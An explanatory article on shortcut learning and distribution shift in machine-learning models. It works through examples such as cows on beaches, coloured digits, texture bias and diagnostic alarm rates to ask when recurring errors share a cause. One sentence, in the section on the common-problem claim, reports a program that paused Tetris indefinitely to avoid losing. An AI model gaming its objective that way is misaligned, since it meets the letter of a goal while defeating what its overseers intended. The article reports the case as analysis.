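# Recurring failure patterns in machine-learning models and whether they form stable types

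## What is a failure pattern, and what would show that it is a distinct type?

A failure pattern in machine learning is a kind of error that recurs across inputs, models or occasions and that an observer can describe in advance. For example, an image classifier may miss animals in unfamiliar surroundings, or a program that detects pneumonia on X-rays may do well on scans from some hospitals and badly on scans from others. Some researchers suspect that such patterns have common causes. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures "are not independent phenomena" and result from shortcuts, which are decision rules that score well on test data similar to the training data but fail when conditions change.

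Much practical work depends on whether failures that look alike share a cause. If they do, a developer who understands one of them understands the rest, and one repair can fix many of them. Otherwise, the name of a pattern is still a useful warning, but developers have to investigate each instance separately.

### Models, tests and random seeds

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or an X-ray into a diagnosis. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. To build one, developers collect examples, called training data, that each pair an input with the right answer (its label). They then run a program that adjusts the numbers inside the model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, rather than writing the rule by hand. Large language models, which produce text, are first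 trained in a similar way, with the next piece of an existing text as the right answer.

Developers hold back some examples as test data to see how well the rule works on inputs not used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of test inputs the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test data, which gives a same-distribution test (often called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). A shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

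Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that learns to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke the link between position and shape. Shape, size and position would each have separated the training examples, and testing on pictures from the same distribution could not have revealed which of them the network was using.

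Training also involves chance, so a single mistake may be an accident of one run. The numbers inside the model start at random values, and the program shuffles the order of the examples. The computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed, so the same recipe yields a different model when the seed changes. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small classifier a hundred times for each source of randomness on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but two models disagreed on 10.7% of the pictures on average. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, ran one recipe 60,000 times. The models classified one test picture correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another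 in 60.7%. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found that the seed also changed language models' scores and individual predictions after fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular task.

### Error, pattern and type

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels a commercial recognition service gave them. The top label for cows in an Alpine pasture was "cow". The labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow", and the closest label for another seaside picture was "mammal".

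Missing the cow on the beach is an error, a wrong output from one model for one input. It belongs to a failure pattern if, over many photographs, the service misses cows away from grass more often than cows on it. Three photographs are too few to establish such a pattern. If it holds, the description "cows away from grass" lets someone pick out the risky pictures before running the model. Beery and colleagues measured a related pattern with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph wild animals when heat or motion triggers them. Their classifier had an error rate of 19.06% at camera sites that appeared in its training data and 41.04% at new sites in the same region with the same species.

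A failure type is a failure pattern whose instances share a cause, so what people learn from some of them applies to the rest. If a model fails to recognize cows at the beach, the likely cause is that it treats grass as evidence of a cow. If so, removing the grass from pictures it gets right should make it get some of them wrong, and training it on cows at the beach might also help it recognize cows in snow. But the beach failures could equally have a mixture of causes, such as glare in some pictures and a very small cow in others. The pattern would be just as real, but it would not be a single type, and a developer who fixed the problem with glare would correct only some of the failures.

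The camera-trap failure pattern alone is not enough to identify its cause. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved, from about 22 percentage points to about 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Scenery is probably part of the explanation. Lighting and camera equipment also change from site to site, and either could account for some of the remaining gap.

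Researchers do not use the terms for failures consistently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international engineering standard that defines a failure as an inability to perform a required function within specified limits, and a failure mode as the way the failure shows itself. It also warns that the meanings of these terms vary between standards. "Systematic" causes more trouble because researchers use it for three different properties. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a fixed model's answers are systematic because the same input always gets the same answer, so even the most isolated error qualifies. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looks for failures of frontier language models that are "systematic rather than one-off", and tests for this by rewording each prompt in 20 ways and sampling 100 responses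 to each version. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), Patterson, South and colleagues call errors systematic when they share a common cause, such as a medical term missing from a program's dictionary, so that one fix resolves many of them. This last definition describes a type, whereas the other two leave the cause open.

### Five questions for the evidence

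Anyone who holds that a pattern is a type needs answers to these questions.

- Do the errors concentrate in groups of inputs that someone can describe? A negative answer would be error rates that are much the same in every such group, or bad groups that vanish on fresh data.
- Do separately built models make the same errors? The answer is no if their errors overlap only as much as their accuracies would produce by chance.
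- Do the errors survive retraining and updates? If a new seed or a new version scatters them over other inputs, they do not.
- Do people who sort the errors agree? They do not if competent people, working from one description, pick out different sets.
- Do the instances share a cause, so that a repair for one works on the others? The telling result against this is a fix that cures some instances and leaves the rest as they were.

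A model's errors can be concentrated in a very small part of a task. In *PROMPT* (2026), a randomised study of the components of clinical prompts, a model had to read an eye chart on which the letter E faces in different directions. With the full prompt, 120 of its 122 wrong readings were on the smallest line, and the ten larger lines produced two errors in 9,360 readings. When the prompt lacked the decoding rule, 63% of the wrong answers gave the direction as "right", whichever way the letter faced. The same task thus produced two patterns. The study attributes the first to a limit of resolution and the second to a bias towards the letter's normal orientation. The researchers noticed the cluster on the smallest line only after the fact. Clusters found that way are often due to chance, because an analyst who divides the data finely enough will find some small group with many errors, but chance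 is an unlikely explanation for 120 of 122 errors falling on one line.

Overlap between models should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if their errors are independent. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) makes this comparison for 14 fast-answering AI systems, which together produced 53,382 cases of reading every fact of a situation correctly and still choosing the wrong action. Of these cases, 56% fell on situations where at least seven systems failed, compared with 16% when each system's errors were shuffled within preset groups of situations. The gap was much smaller for situations where at least three systems failed, which held 85% of the cases, compared with 78% after shuffling.

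Even when two models make the same errors clearly more often than chance predicts, this does not establish that the errors have a common mechanism. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) calls errors on the same inputs a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different procedures. A lack of overlap does not rule out a type either. Errors peculiar to one model may all come from one flaw in its training data, though findings about them would then apply only to that model.

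Retraining a model tests whether there is a stable failure pattern to explain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens repeated runs to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length. Repeated runs matter most when the test data differ from the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records performed alike on same-distribution tests but differently on stress tests when little more than the random seed had changed, so a weakness found in one model may be missing from another trained in nearly the same way. Updates raise the same doubt because, as Patterson and colleagues note, the company that hosts a language model can replace it without any change to the user's code.

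In Jordan's 60,000 runs, the two pictures with success rates of 36.2% and 60.7% were both classified correctly 21.83% of the time, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent. If a common cause had been present in some runs and absent in others, the two errors should have occurred together more often than chance. Only five pairs of pictures in the whole test set departed from independence by more than two percentage points, though Jordan found that this independence no longer held when training and test data came from different distributions. The result also does not rule out a cause that operates in every run.

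Agreement between people is one of these tests, and it can be harder to pass than it sounds. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) asked ten people experienced with question-answering systems to recreate "imprecise answer boundaries", an error category from a published analysis. The participants were confident that they had captured it, but their versions covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors.

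Causes are the hardest to establish, and showing that an error repeats does not show what caused it. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The study concludes that false beliefs, rather than random guessing, cause the great majority of errors. That may be true, but the ratio does not prove it. Suppose a model has no false beliefs, always answers half of the questions correctly, and guesses on the other half with an even chance of being right. Its chance of an error on the second version would be one in two after an error on the first and one in six after a correct answer, which gives a ratio of 3.

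Intervention is better evidence. Wu and colleagues examined 192 errors in which a question-answering model had apparently chosen a distractor, for example the wrong person's name in a passage that mentions several people. They replaced the distractor with a meaningless symbol. The model then gave the right answer in 48% of cases and a different wrong answer in 29%, nearly always another distractor. In the remaining 23% it chose the same stretch of text as before, now containing the symbol, so something else must have caused those errors. *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026) describes a cleaner case, in which the language model Opus 4.8 failed one of six programming tasks on all five attempts and a corrective rule fixed the failure. This identifies a remedy for one task, but evidence of a type would require the rule to fix failures on tasks that its author had not looked at.

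### Error rates and collections of anecdotes

A high error rate leaves all five questions open because it measures only how many errors a model made, not where they occurred. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Errors spread evenly across all groups could have produced the same 90%, and the same program would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the result for each input, which few publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such releases routine and offers an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models as a start.

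Anecdotes have a different defect as evidence for distinct types. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) started with a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies contributed by journalism professionals, and kept the 283 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They tagged these cases and merged the tags over several rounds into four broad groups, including engineering failures and attempts at impossible tasks. The collection is well suited to their purpose of showing that deployed AI often does not work. But it cannot show that the groups are types, because it includes only cases that attracted a journalist's attention and has no successes to compare them with.

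The 192 distractor errors show how misleading it can be to count only failures. Four of the ten participants in Wu and colleagues' study had independently proposed the distractor explanation, and 192 fitting examples, 5.7% of all the model's errors, would have looked like solid support. But the model was exactly right on 79% of the questions whose passages contained a possible distractor, compared with 80% of all questions with that general kind of answer (such as a name, date or number). Distractors did cause some of the errors, as the replacement experiment showed, but their presence hardly raised the error rate. The participants who had believed the explanation rejected or revised it after counting the right answers too.

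## How does a model come to rely on a shortcut?

The stars-and-moons network learned to use position instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues argue that such shortcuts arise when the training data contain a cue that can stand in for the intended one and the learning process favours that cue over the alternatives.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

A trained model applies a decision rule, which assigns an output to every possible input. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each inside the one before.

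- The largest set contains all rules, including useless ones. One of them answers "star" whenever a picture has a white pixel, which fails because the moons have white pixels too.
- The second contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, which means that they depend on accidents of the training pictures and fail on new pictures from the same source.
- The third contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test. For stars and moons, a rule could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
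- The innermost set contains the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change.

Shortcuts are the rules that pass the same-distribution test but lie outside the innermost set. A shifted test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut relies on. For example, varying the size of the objects would defeat a rule that counts white pixels but would not lower the score of a rule that uses position.

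Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right feature to use. People bring that expectation themselves, and a network cannot infer it from examples that fit all three rules. But the network's design can rule out some shortcuts in advance. The toy network had a separate connection from every pixel, so it could use position directly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over a picture.

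Animals also find unintended solutions. Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, was responding to unconscious signals from his trainer. Geirhos and colleagues pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. The rats lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

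### Cows, camels and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a collection contains photos of 500 cows and 500 camels, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. One rule classifies the animals by background alone. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Test pictures | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
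| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All, in these proportions | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| All, with backgrounds balanced | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

The background rule scores five percentage points higher than the shape rule on test data from the same distribution as the training data. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape rule. This measure depends on the choice of groups. If the only groups are "cows" and "camels", the background rule scores 95% on both, so its worst-group accuracy is also 95%.

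Using both cues would not improve accuracy here. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the two rules disagree on 14% of the pictures. The background is right in 9.5% of all pictures and the shape in 4.5%, so it is more accurate to follow the background every time. In this example, the data alone are enough to produce the shortcut, because any method that minimizes errors on them will end up relying on grass and sand.

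Researchers have built datasets with the same structure. One is Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) used a version in which the digit's colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule that used only shape could score at most 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 91.1% accuracy in training but 23.7% on a test in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

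The same study trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits. The network was 94.61% accurate on average but only 40.35% accurate on blond men, who appeared in just 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures. This case is harder to explain by the data alone, since hair colour defines the label and is usually visible.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules when more complex ones would fit the data equally well. Researchers first proposed it to explain why large neural networks usually do well on new data from the same source, even though they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. The same preference can also lead to a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears, where a rule that looks only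 at colour is very simple and fails only on polar bears.

To test the idea, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight cuts a rule must make to separate the two classes. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero on a line and all negative ones to the left, the rule needs one cut. If the classes alternate in five bands, it needs four. They then made artificial data in which each example had one feature that required one cut and 49 that required four. Each feature predicted the label perfectly.

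After training the networks, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a feature among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data.

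A version with pictures gave the same result. Each picture combined a handwritten 0 with a car, or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on cars and trucks alone.

In the experiment most relevant to the cows and camels, Shah and colleagues limited the simple feature to at most 95% accuracy and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. This would correspond to a network relying on the background even when the animal's shape always gives the right answer. The complex features predicted the labels better, so the preference for the simple feature must come from the way the networks learn.

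These data were artificial, designed to separate simple from complex features, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to real data. Networks also don't have to ignore the complex half of the pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and found networks that did use the vehicles. It did so by treating the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as the most important features.

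There is also no agreed definition of "simple". *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) recounts that other researchers have defined a simple feature as one that varies slowly across the input, one that a model with few parameters can learn, or one that is easy to read off an untrained network. Unless simplicity is defined independently of what networks learn, saying that they learn the simplest feature is nearly circular. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the word and distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In these terms, a shortcut feature is more available and less predictive than the intended one.

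### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism by which learning one feature prevents a network from learning another. It follows from how training adjusts the network's numbers. The training program calculates a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and a gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the loss. It then changes the numbers to reduce the loss.

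With cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, an example influences training less once the network confidently gets it right. In a two-class task, the example's pull on the output equals the probability the network still gives to the wrong class, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the right answer.

In the cow and camel example, all 1,000 pictures affect the network's training at first. If the background is quicker to learn than the shape, the network soon becomes confident about the 950 animals in their usual places. Those pictures then have almost no effect on training, even though they contain good examples of cow and camel shapes. Only the 50 exceptions still have a strong effect, and a large network can simply memorize them.

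*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a more general definition. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature in the training data and z₂* the network's response to the second feature after training. The first feature starves the second if dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, meaning that strengthening the first lowers the final response to the second. They proved that this happens for two linked features of unequal strength in a network wide enough to behave almost like a linear model.

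They also showed this with points on a plane. When the two classes were slightly entangled, a network drew a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the classes were a little further apart, a straight line could separate them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, another optimizer and several standard techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

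If overconfidence cuts off learning, limiting confidence should let the network learn more features. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs. On coloured digits, accuracy on the reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. On the portraits, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. The penalized network had still learned the colours, and coloured pictures without digits misled it as often as they misled the ordinary network. It did better on complete pictures because it had also learned the shapes, as the starvation account predicts. However, the researchers tuned the method on coloured digits with access to the test conditions, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for a practical remedy.

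Starvation can also delay the learning of a feature without preventing it permanently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network on a coloured-digit task learned colour rapidly at first, and that the digits became dominant only later. Noise in the data could keep colour dominant.

Confidence is not the only source of the preference, according to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Large clusters produce features that the network learns faster, and these features also keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, with squared error as the loss and cluster centres at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

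w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With m and v both equal to 1, the 475 cows on grass (π = 0.475) get a weight of 0.32 and the 25 cows on sand get 0.024, a thirteenth as much. If the pictures within each cluster were identical (v = 0), both weights would be 1. So the imbalance persists because cows on grass differ from one another, and Lim and colleagues found that it can persist even with the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed.

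### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence of an unintended preference in image classifiers comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When an answer named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

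ImageNet makes this possible because small details are often enough to identify an object. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same kind of network, trained on the repainted pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. Since only the data had changed, the texture bias could not be a fixed property of the architecture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) supported this conclusion, finding that models with self-attention (a mechanism that relates distant parts of the input) in place of convolution had about as much texture bias as ordinary networks.

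In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that texture was the main cue. They argue that the "texture" in the 2018 pictures also carried colour and fragments of shape, and that it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall outline. With 36 squares, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

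The first experiment shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, while the second shows which cue it can do without. By Burgert and colleagues' own metrics, their smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, so the 80% may understate how much the network needs texture. Shuffled squares also look unlike anything in the training data, which could explain part of the fall to 28%. Both studies still indicate that the older networks depended much more on small local details than on the outline of the whole object, though it is less clear whether those details count as texture or local shape.

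### A shortcut of one pixel

A cue can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop people from training models on pictures without permission. For each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, they chose one position and one colour, and set the pixel at that position to that colour in every training picture of the category. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures got 15.56% of unaltered test pictures right, compared with 94.01% after normal training. Guessing would give 10%.

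A normally trained network classified 99.52% of the altered pictures correctly, so the objects were still recognizable despite the altered pixel. To check what the network trained on altered pictures had learned, Wu and colleagues moved the pixels onto pictures from other categories. The network chose the category associated with the pixel 72.43% of the time. Even a network that had already learned to recognize the objects stopped generalizing well when its training continued on altered pictures.

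In this case the cue was perfectly reliable during training, which is rare in natural data. The experiment still complicates the question of what makes a feature available. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and the network preferred the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. Size therefore affects availability, but even a single pixel can be highly available if it always has the same position and an extreme colour.

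### Recent explanations of the preference

Hermann and colleagues compared different networks on the same artificial data. Linear models relied on each of the two features about as much as an ideal statistical classifier would. Networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units were biased towards the more available feature, and deeper networks were more strongly biased.

The amount of training data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Writing down a rule takes L bits, and correcting its predictions takes D bits per example, so the total for N examples is L + N × D. A complex rule that predicts better than a simple one gives the shorter description once N exceeds the difference in their L values divided by the difference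 in their D values.

Suppose the background rule for cows and camels takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000. The background rule is wrong 5% of the time, so correcting its errors takes 0.286 bits per picture. A shape rule that is wrong 2% of the time would take only 0.141 bits per picture, so its total description would become the shorter one after about 6,200 pictures (900 / 0.145). The shape rule in the table is wrong 10% of the time and takes 0.469 bits per picture, so its total would always be longer. On this account, more data of the same kind can remove a shortcut only if the intended feature is the better predictor.

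Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits by varying how reliable and how complex the features were. The points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions. More data could also do harm, because when the pictures contained complex watermarks that revealed their source, networks used the digits' shapes at moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks when they had more. The theory does not fully explain the preference, because it measures the length of a rule by how quickly a network learns that feature in isolation, and so assumes that some features are quicker to learn than others.

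Which features a model learns faster depends partly on its architecture. Paren compared transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, with plain layered networks. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made the feature less available, and random errors made it less predictive. Transformers handled errors better than the plain networks did, but handled long strings worse. In one test, five short features each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and a longer one always did. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most settings they failed to learn the reliable feature when it was ten bits or longer. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

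The optimizer, the procedure that updates the network's numbers, also influences whether a model comes to rely on a shortcut. In a simple linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the newer optimizer Muon, does not follow this order. The paper also points to evidence that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features, so losing this bias toward learning simple structure first may not protect against shortcuts.

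Optimizers that do not use gradients also favour simple solutions, so gradient descent cannot be the whole cause of this preference. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) relates this to the volume hypothesis, which holds that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible networks, so almost any search is likely to find one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, suggests that networks may favour patterns for occurring disproportionately often rather than for being simple, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. The pictures of digits and vehicles do not rule this out. Handwritten zeros look much more alike than cars do, so the network sees nearly the same digit thousands of times but few cars that closely resemble one another. Frequency could also explain the result of Lim and colleagues, in which the larger cluster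 wins.

### The claim of a common problem

Geirhos and colleagues regard many of deep learning's problems as "different symptoms of the same underlying problem", which they call shortcut learning. Besides the cow on the beach and pneumonia detectors that recognize the hospital, their examples include language models that rely on single words, a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, and an Amazon hiring tool that inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges.

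Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that cause wrong answers) "at least partly" to shortcuts, and they say that some unfair decisions by algorithms have other origins. In their account, the architecture, training data, loss and optimizer together determine which solution is easiest to learn, and researchers still have to work out how the four interact.

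## How do models fail when conditions of use differ from training?

Testing a model on data from the same distribution as its training data predicts its performance in use only if the data it receives there are also similar. Often they are not, for example because a hospital buys new scanners, a disease becomes rarer, or doctors change the definition of a diagnosis. Any such difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. Different kinds of shift can lower a model's score by the same amount but require different fixes, so a drop in score at a new site is not enough to identify the cause.

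### Changes in the inputs, the labels and the link between them

Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y its label, such as "pneumonia". P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) how likely a label is for a given input. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

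The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions three forms of shift with established names, each corresponding to a change in one factor.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs: P(x) differs between training and use, but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hospital starts to treat older patients, but an X-ray with a given appearance still means what it meant before.
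- Label shift is a change in how common the labels are: P(y) differs, but P(x|y) stays the same. Pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two: P(y|x) differs. Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, and some X-rays that used to count as positive no longer do.

The categories overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, P(y|x) changes too, because a suspicious shadow is now more likely to be something else. Label shift is the special case in which class frequencies change but the appearance of each class does not. Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly, but training makes a model fit well only where it has examples.

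### One fall with three possible causes

Suppose a diagnostic model raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, 1,000 patients produce 180 correct alarms (90% of 200) and 80 false ones (10% of 800), so 69% of the alarms are correct. In a clinic where 2% are ill, the same model produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only about 16% of the alarms are correct, even though the model's overall accuracy is 90% in both clinics.

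A clinic that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can easily correct for this fall without retraining the model. An alarm from this model multiplies the odds of illness by nine (0.9 / 0.1). In the first clinic, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a 69% chance of illness. In the second, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, which is a 16% chance.

Other shifts can produce the same symptom. In the table below, the share of correct alarms falls from 69% to 50% in three ways.

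| Situation, per 1,000 patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic, 20% ill | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Only 10% ill | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| New scanner makes healthy lungs look suspicious | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| Stricter definition of the disease | 130 | 130 | 50% |

If the disease has become rarer, sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, and the odds calculation gives exactly 50% as the share of alarms that are correct. With the new scanner, specificity falls to 77.5%, so the clinic has to change the model or the images. Under the stricter definition of the disease, the model raises the same 260 alarms for the same patients, but 50 of those patients no longer count as ill. Labelling them by the old definition would bring the share of correct alarms back to 69%.

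Medical studies often report the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so label shift alone cannot explain a fall in it.

In *Toward universal representations of the living*, Vallée (2026) distinguishes similar causes for why medical models perform worse at new hospitals: shortcuts, changes in prevalence or patient mix, and labels that differ between institutions. More than one of these can occur at once.

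### Four shifts between subpopulations

Data in use often contain the same groups as the training data but in other proportions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe each input by its core features, written x_core, which represent the label, and by attributes a, which do not. For a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape is a core feature and the background is an attribute. Bayes' rule then gives

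P(y|x) = [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] × P(y).

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor stays the same between training and use. The second is the contribution of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. In the earlier cow and camel example, 95% of the cows and 50% of all animals stood on grass. For a blurred outline that could equally be either animal, the second factor is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so grass raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 95%. With balanced backgrounds, the factor is 1 and grass doesn't change the probability.

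The framework yields four basic shifts:

- A spurious correlation ties an attribute to a label in training only: P(a|y, x_core) is much greater than P(a|x_core) in the training data and equal to it in the test data. Cows on grass are an example.
- With attribute imbalance, one attribute is much more common than another in training: P(a|y, x_core) is much greater than P(a′|y, x_core), while the two are equal in the test data. Both animals might appear mostly in daylight and rarely at night.
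- With class imbalance, one label is much more common than another: P(y) is much greater than P(y′) in training and equal to it in the test data. There might be 900 cows and 100 camels.
- Attribute generalization requires a model to handle an attribute it has never met: P(a|y, x_core) is zero in training and above zero in the test data, as when snow appears only in the test pictures.

The formula for spurious correlation misses cases where the core features fully determine the label. Knowing the label then adds no information beyond those features, so the two probabilities are equal however closely the attribute follows the label. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple feature even when other features predicted the label perfectly. The formula would not count that as a spurious correlation.

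Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records, to find out which repairs work on which shift. They assigned each dataset to its dominant shift. In the main comparison, the methods received no information about the attributes. The researchers also split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, which turns the features into a label, and balanced the training examples for one part or the other. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, in percentage points.

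| Dominant shift | Balancing the feature extractor | Balancing the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

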